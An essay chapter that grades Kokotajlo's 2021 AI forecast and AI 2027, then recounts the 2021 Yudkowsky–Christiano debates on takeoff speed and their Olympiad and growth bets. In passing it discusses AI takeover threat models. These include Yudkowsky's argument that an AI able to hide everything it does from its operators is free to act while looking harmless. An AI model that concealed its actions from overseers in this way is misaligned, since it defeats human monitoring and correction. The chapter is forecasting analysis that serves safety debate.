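Kokotajlo opened this chapter by writing that "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned", and that assistants were doing serious economic work. That has happened, most clearly in programming. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding about fourfold on average. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead suspected that this was an overestimate (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), and Kokotajlo's own figure was twofold. He had also expected AI friends that play video games with their owners to be popular, but they have not caught on. Claude Opus 4.7 beat Pokémon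 Red for the first time only in May 2026, and took about 112,000 steps, according to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

He expected hundreds of millions of people to be talking to chatbots regularly, which was too low. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026).

He also wrote that the new products would not yet have accelerated world growth, even though investors would be wildly enthusiastic about them. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the International Monetary Fund expected growth of 3.1% in 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025. The fund's economists thought the AI boom was offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas, so AI may be adding to growth even though overall growth has fallen. One of the fund's officials listed an AI-related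 fall in share prices among the risks.

The prediction of a divided internet is the clearest failure. Kokotajlo imagined four territories, belonging to the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, each with its own censorship and chatbots. In the right's territory, Mormons set up a "Christian Coalition" with its own email, social network and payment system. Elon Musk did buy Twitter and Donald Trump did found Truth Social, but Kokotajlo conceded that plenty of left-wing users had stayed on Twitter. Collier added that AI models, even Chinese ones, give much the same answers to many controversial political questions.

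His prediction about chatbots' feelings is harder to grade. In the story, people ask chatbots millions of times a day what it is like to be one, and training rewards the answers people enjoy. Flat denials bore people, so the chatbots learn to talk about pain, pleasure and an unjust system. In reality, companies did start with chatbots that flatly denied having feelings, and some later moved away from this. According to Kokotajlo, Anthropic tries to give Claude a virtuous character, xAI presents Grok as a seeker after truth, and OpenAI treats its models as tools. Collier thought the choices behind Claude and Grok came from their developers' convictions. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market, and called the prediction partly right and partly wrong.

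### How much does the record prove?

Some people who knew the story well have praised it more than its score justifies. Alexander wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* in April 2025, then immediately listed exceptions. In the February grading, a little over half of the predictions for the first three years were fully right. That is still remarkable for a detailed story written more than a year before ChatGPT. But nobody has graded a rival story from 2021 in the same way, so it's unclear how well another informed person would have done.

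Thane (2025), a LessWrong commenter, asked whether the best-informed people of 2021 would have found the story a little boring. Kokotajlo remembered acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic telling him that it seemed about right. If so, the credit belongs partly to a small community whose expectations few outsiders knew. Kokotajlo didn't see this as much of an objection. In his experience, people make unusually good predictions by paying attention to the right things before others do and then extrapolating in fairly basic ways.

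The larger problem is that the story stops in 2026, before the most drastic events Kokotajlo expected. In a later note under the post, he explained that his median estimate for the arrival of AGI had been about 2029 when he wrote it, and that AI takes over in his unfinished draft of the 2027 chapter. He expected a "singularity", with change too fast for people to follow, between 2027 and 2029. He had found the takeover difficult to write and had posted the rest first. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was more than twenty years away had accepted the story without noticing what it was leading to.

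He challenged those readers to name an ability that AI would need to speed up AI research or take over, and that the AIs in his story did not already have in a weak but fast-improving form. The challenge is fair, but someone could accept the whole 2026 chapter and still expect the last steps to take decades. One reader who answered the note put AGI in the mid-2030s and the singularity's real effects twenty years after that. Kokotajlo and such readers disagreed least about the years that the published chapters cover. The chapters' accuracy is therefore good evidence for his way of extrapolating trends, but much weaker evidence for the AI takeover he had planned to write about for 2027.

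### AI 2027

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022, left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. There he and several colleagues, including Lifland and Alexander, wrote the sequel, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. In this scenario, AI agents improve gradually until 2027, then become good enough at programming to speed up AI research, and reach superintelligence by early 2028. Alexander described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The team later stressed in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that they had never been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had moved from 2029 to 2027 in late 2022. It was 2028 when the scenario came out, and the end of 2030 by January 2026.

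This time he had included enough numbers to compare the pace of events with the story's. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, they had expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They calculated the 65% by averaging across categories, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute. Counting each prediction equally gives 75%.

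As more data came in, the estimate rose to between 70% and 90% by August 2026. In November, the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI's contribution to research speed was therefore five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

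The five-month lead is for one quantity, while the 65% was an average over many. METR also would not have been surprised if the true figure were between 1.3 and 3 times the historical rate. Even so, all the authors now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, in 2027 there will be an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI.

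## September 2021 to February 2022: the debates on takeoff, and the bet that followed

Kokotajlo's story stopped in 2026, with AI in wide use and the world economy still growing at an ordinary rate. The year's longest argument was about what would come next. In September 2021 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the non-profit where Yudkowsky works, began hosting chatroom conversations about AGI. Yudkowsky took part in nearly all of them. Other participants included Cotra, Shah, Richard Ngo, Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI. The conversations ran until late November, and MIRI published the logs almost unedited between November 2021 and February 2022.

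### Christiano's test

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano had said he expected a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. At the usual growth rate of 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. People call Christiano's view "slow takeoff", although he expected the economy to grow six times as fast as usual before the most powerful AI exists.

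He reasoned that because many people are trying to make AI useful, somebody will be able to build a slightly worse system before anyone can build an incredibly powerful one. The slightly worse system would also be very valuable, so they will build it and put it to work. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that takes over the world, another company could have raised half as much six months earlier and trained a weaker one that still transforms the world.

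He reasoned the same way about AI research. At some point AI would make the whole field progress twice as fast. The next doubling in speed might take six months, and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would all fit into a single year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months). Christiano therefore expected progress to be very fast at the end, as Yudkowsky did, but they disagreed about the years before it.

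### Yudkowsky's replies

On 14 September, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section, and he and Christiano debated it live that night. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He denied that a system with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the impact. No earlier company had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value. The almost critical nuclear pile that preceded the first critical one, in Chicago, was the same pile an hour earlier. If each neutron in a pile leads to 0.999 more on average, the reaction dies out, and at 1.001 it keeps growing. Yudkowsky thought an AI that improves itself could cross a similar threshold.

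He saw other thresholds in an AI's circumstances. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has good reason to behave, because they would catch it misbehaving, but one that can hide everything is free to act. The operators see a harmless system in both cases and discover the difference only when it's too late.

Yudkowsky also expected regulation to keep AI's effects out of the economic growth figures. He said people can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would change little. He also argued that governments that forbid people to build houses will forbid AIs to build them. Christiano answered that the growth would come from factories, robots, solar panels and computer chips, and that the whole world was unlikely to refuse those. If Yudkowsky is right about regulation, world output is a poor measure of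 how close AI is to being dangerous.

### Chimpanzees and Go

Yudkowsky's favourite example was the human brain. Chimpanzees have nearly all the same biological machinery, but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano had replied in his essay that evolution wasn't optimising for usefulness. The ability to do science was a side effect of selection for other things, and side effects can change abruptly. AI developers do optimise for usefulness, so he expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly. Yudkowsky thought the example still showed that a small change to a brain suited to a chimpanzee's life could produce one able to design a nuclear plant.

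When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed this on 21 September, Cotra asked what would follow if the main difference between chimpanzees and humans was brain size. Yudkowsky said that intelligence would then be less frightening, because scaling it up would predictably give more of the same. But he thought that in that case large dinosaurs, for which a bigger brain would have been a relatively small burden, should have developed humanlike intelligence first. Christiano believed that size did explain most of the difference. Brains had been growing quickly in both primates and birds long before humans appeared, which suggested to him that the important change came earlier. Yudkowsky conceded that his view didn't require a major innovation between chimpanzees and humans. That makes the example weaker, since the sudden jump in impact may have come from a gradual change in brains.

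They also argued about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Yudkowsky considered it a modest innovation that had broken the trend, and Christiano worked out by how much. Go programs had been improving by about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results. DeepMind's best later version was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which meant sixteen years of progress in five, or eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and flattering test conditions, Christiano settled on about ten years, twice his first estimate. He thought the jump happened because very few people had worked on Go before a large laboratory took it up, whereas everybody would be working on anything close to AGI.

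Chess didn't help Yudkowsky and Christiano resolve their disagreement. Yudkowsky guessed, without a strong opinion, that the curve of chess ratings would jump with IBM's Deep Blue and again with DeepMind's programs. Christiano posted the best chess programs' ratings by year, but neural networks had entered the list too recently to show their full effect. Yudkowsky also remembered superforecasters giving AlphaGo a 20% chance against Lee Sedol. A reader checked two forecasting sites and found about 65% on both, so Yudkowsky had probably overstated how much the result surprised people.

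### Looking for a disagreement that would show up in time

Christiano was annoyed at being told that reality kept surprising people like him, and offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky named. Yudkowsky had trouble naming one, because his forecasts for the next few years would extend the same trend lines as any good forecaster's, and he said he didn't know much about the period before the end.

Cotra kept trying to find where Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed. Her best attempt was to ask how long a given AI would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. For a weak enough system, the answer is "forever". She suggested that Yudkowsky expected this time to drop from forever to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling. Christiano agreed that this was probably the main disagreement. He thought an AI that could do it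 in two hours would come years after one that needed two years. Nobody can measure how long existing systems would need.

She then proposed choosing a set of benchmarks and betting on how many would rise above the trend within two or three years. Yudkowsky was reluctant. Developers aim for high benchmark scores, so he expected the scores to stay on trend even if they stopped measuring anything important.

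From 22 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky tried working backwards from the end. Yudkowsky said the world would look a little more like the one Christiano expected if somebody spent more than $50 billion on one model, and much more like it if they spent $10 trillion. Christiano would see it as a worrying sign if AI could fully replace programmers while investment in it stayed small.

He also said he would be surprised by any clever idea that helped more than spending four times as much on compute. Yudkowsky asked about the transformer, the 2017 network design on which GPT-3 is based. Christiano looked up the original paper and found that the transformer had cut the compute needed by a factor of about ten for English-to-French translation and about a hundred for English-to-German. He admitted that this was evidence against him, but still expected such gains to shrink as the field grew.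 People could check this disagreement, but later estimates of algorithmic progress don't settle it because they combine the effects of many separate ideas.

Ngo had similar trouble getting predictions out of Yudkowsky's theory. Much of the theory rested on "consequentialism", by which Yudkowsky meant searching through possible futures and picking the actions that lead to the highest-scoring ones. According to MIRI's summary of their talk on 14 September, Ngo doubted that this idea was very useful for predicting how extremely powerful AI would behave.

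### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that contradicted Christiano's view. A program called EfficientZero had learned Atari games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play, and its median score was 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky wanted to know how many frames an older program would have needed to do as well. The blogger Gwern guessed that an improved version of MuZero, DeepMind's earlier system, would have needed about four times as many.

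Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a fourfold gain was surprising. Christiano estimated that the two previous years had brought roughly fourfold and twofold gains, so another fourfold gain was "not mindblowing". People had worked on this benchmark for only about two years, MuZero had never held the record on it, and simply combining two published methods would have beaten the record. If DeepMind had made a serious attempt and failed, he would have given a jump like this a 10–20% chance.

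Ngo pressed Christiano on that, arguing that DeepMind seemed to regard both Atari and learning from little data as steps towards AGI. If it had neglected them anyway, the last step to AGI might be neglected too. Christiano replied that learning Atari in two hours had no economic value and that few people cared about it. Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's whole view depended on AGI coming out of mainstream research. Christiano said it did, because he expected anything close to transformative AI to have far more work behind it than language models had in 2021.

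So far that assumption has held up well. The AI systems that now do serious economic work grew out of language models, which became the most crowded and expensive part of the field. Yudkowsky had also thought this possible, but less typical of the history of technology.

### Why speed and dates are separate questions

Someone could expect AGI in 2030 after several years of extraordinary growth, or in 2060 with no warning. But people tended to pair early dates with abrupt takeoff and later dates with gradual takeoff, partly because Christiano seemed to expect both later dates and a gradual takeoff.

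The questions of timelines and takeoff constrain each other, because a very early AGI would leave little time for a four-year doubling to finish first. When Yudkowsky asked what it would mean if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025, Christiano said that important assumptions behind his forecast would have failed.

Christiano's essay had also argued that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. That is true if the date of superintelligence is fixed, because the large effects have to start earlier. Yudkowsky called this misleading. People who believed in slow takeoff usually also expected superintelligence to arrive later, so they expected the large effects at a later date too.

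### The Olympiad bet

In the comments under the log of their discussion, Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found something to bet on: the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students with six very hard problems. Christiano guessed that in five years programs would solve about 10% of the problems on its shortlist, leaving out geometry and one type of inequality that suits computers. Yudkowsky thought progress could be sudden if more people worked on automated proof. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of AI winning gold by 2025 at about 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more.

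Christiano's first estimate was below 4%. He then noticed from past contests that in some years solving four problems was enough for gold, so a program might get lucky with an easy set. He raised his estimate for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. Under the terms he published in February 2022, the program had to exist before the contest and work within the students' time limits, and it could succeed in any year from 2022 to 2025.

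They were betting credibility, not money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the event twice the probability that Christiano had. If it didn't, Christiano would have given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. In bits, where one bit is a factor of two, the stakes were:

gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky

no gold: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13, or about 1/8 bit to Christiano

Someone who had trusted the two equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if none did. A gold would shift trust more because both expected AI to fail. Christiano later said that advising people to update this much was too strong, since neither of them had studied the question carefully. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so neither could gain or lose credit on it.

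In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved the first five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. One reader of the bet thought this was close to a win for Yudkowsky but didn't yet meet the terms. Another thought it did meet Yudkowsky's condition that the capability exist by the end of 2025. Christiano had said in advance that if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problem, he would move towards Yudkowsky's view, but somewhat less than if it had solved that problem too.

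Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argued that the medals revealed little about new abilities. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rated the difficulty of the five solved problems at 25 or below. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that spring, and Google's AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Chen rated the sixth problem 50, a rating he had given to only two others since 2000. The contest therefore had no problems in the range where the new models could have shown a new ability. Epoch did credit the new models with reliability, because they had only one submission and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

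This is a good argument about what anyone learned in July 2025, but it does little to defend Christiano's 2021 forecast. If AI could already solve such problems before the contest, his 8% looks worse. He was unlucky that the set was easy, which was the risk he had identified. His guess of 10% of the shortlist is harder to excuse. It didn't depend on medal thresholds, and more than a year before the five years were up, two systems had solved most of the non-geometry problems in an actual contest. Still, the bet was about the speed of progress in mathematics, and a person could win it and be wrong about takeoff.

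### The growth bet, and where the question stands

Christiano also offered a bet closer to the main dispute. He gave a better than 25% chance that, before 2045, automation would make the world economy grow by more than 10% a year for four years in a row. Growth from other causes, such as recovery from a pandemic, wouldn't count. Four years of 10% growth would make the economy 46% larger, so this is easier to achieve than his four-year doubling. But Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was visibly about to end, which Christiano found unsatisfying. Any bet on the main dispute had the same problem, because the two men agreed about most of what would happen before the events that would make it pointless to collect.

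By late 2026 neither of the doublings in Christiano's test had happened, and the International Monetary Fund still expected growth of only about 3% for the year. The test's four-year doubling could come from steady growth of 19% a year, or from growth of 3%, 10%, 25% and 45% in successive years. If growth went straight from 3% to 100%, Yudkowsky would be right.

Some of the smaller signs they discussed have now appeared. In September 2021, Yudkowsky suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, would be evidence for his view if it came before AI had greatly increased economic growth. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance to an automated proof before sustained world growth of 7% a year, and added that it would be "not that surprising". Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40% to 65%, depending on when the world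 ended. A proof made with AI came in November 2026, while growth was still near 3%. If it counts as automated, it favours Yudkowsky's view by at most two to one.

Revenue growth looks more like what Christiano described. OpenAI's revenue grew about tenfold in the two years to the end of 2025, but the growth came from a series of steadily better products, not from a prototype without precursors.

METR estimates that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. This is close to the milestone Christiano described in 2021, though he meant the whole field and METR's rough figure is for one company. On his rough schedule, the next doubling would come about six months later. Christiano had also described the fastest takeoff he found plausible to Cotra and Yudkowsky. In that scenario, AI speeds up its own research before it has had much effect on the physical economy.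 He considered it "kind of unlikely but at least coherent". It looks more likely now than it did then, because research is accelerating while the world economy is growing at 3%.
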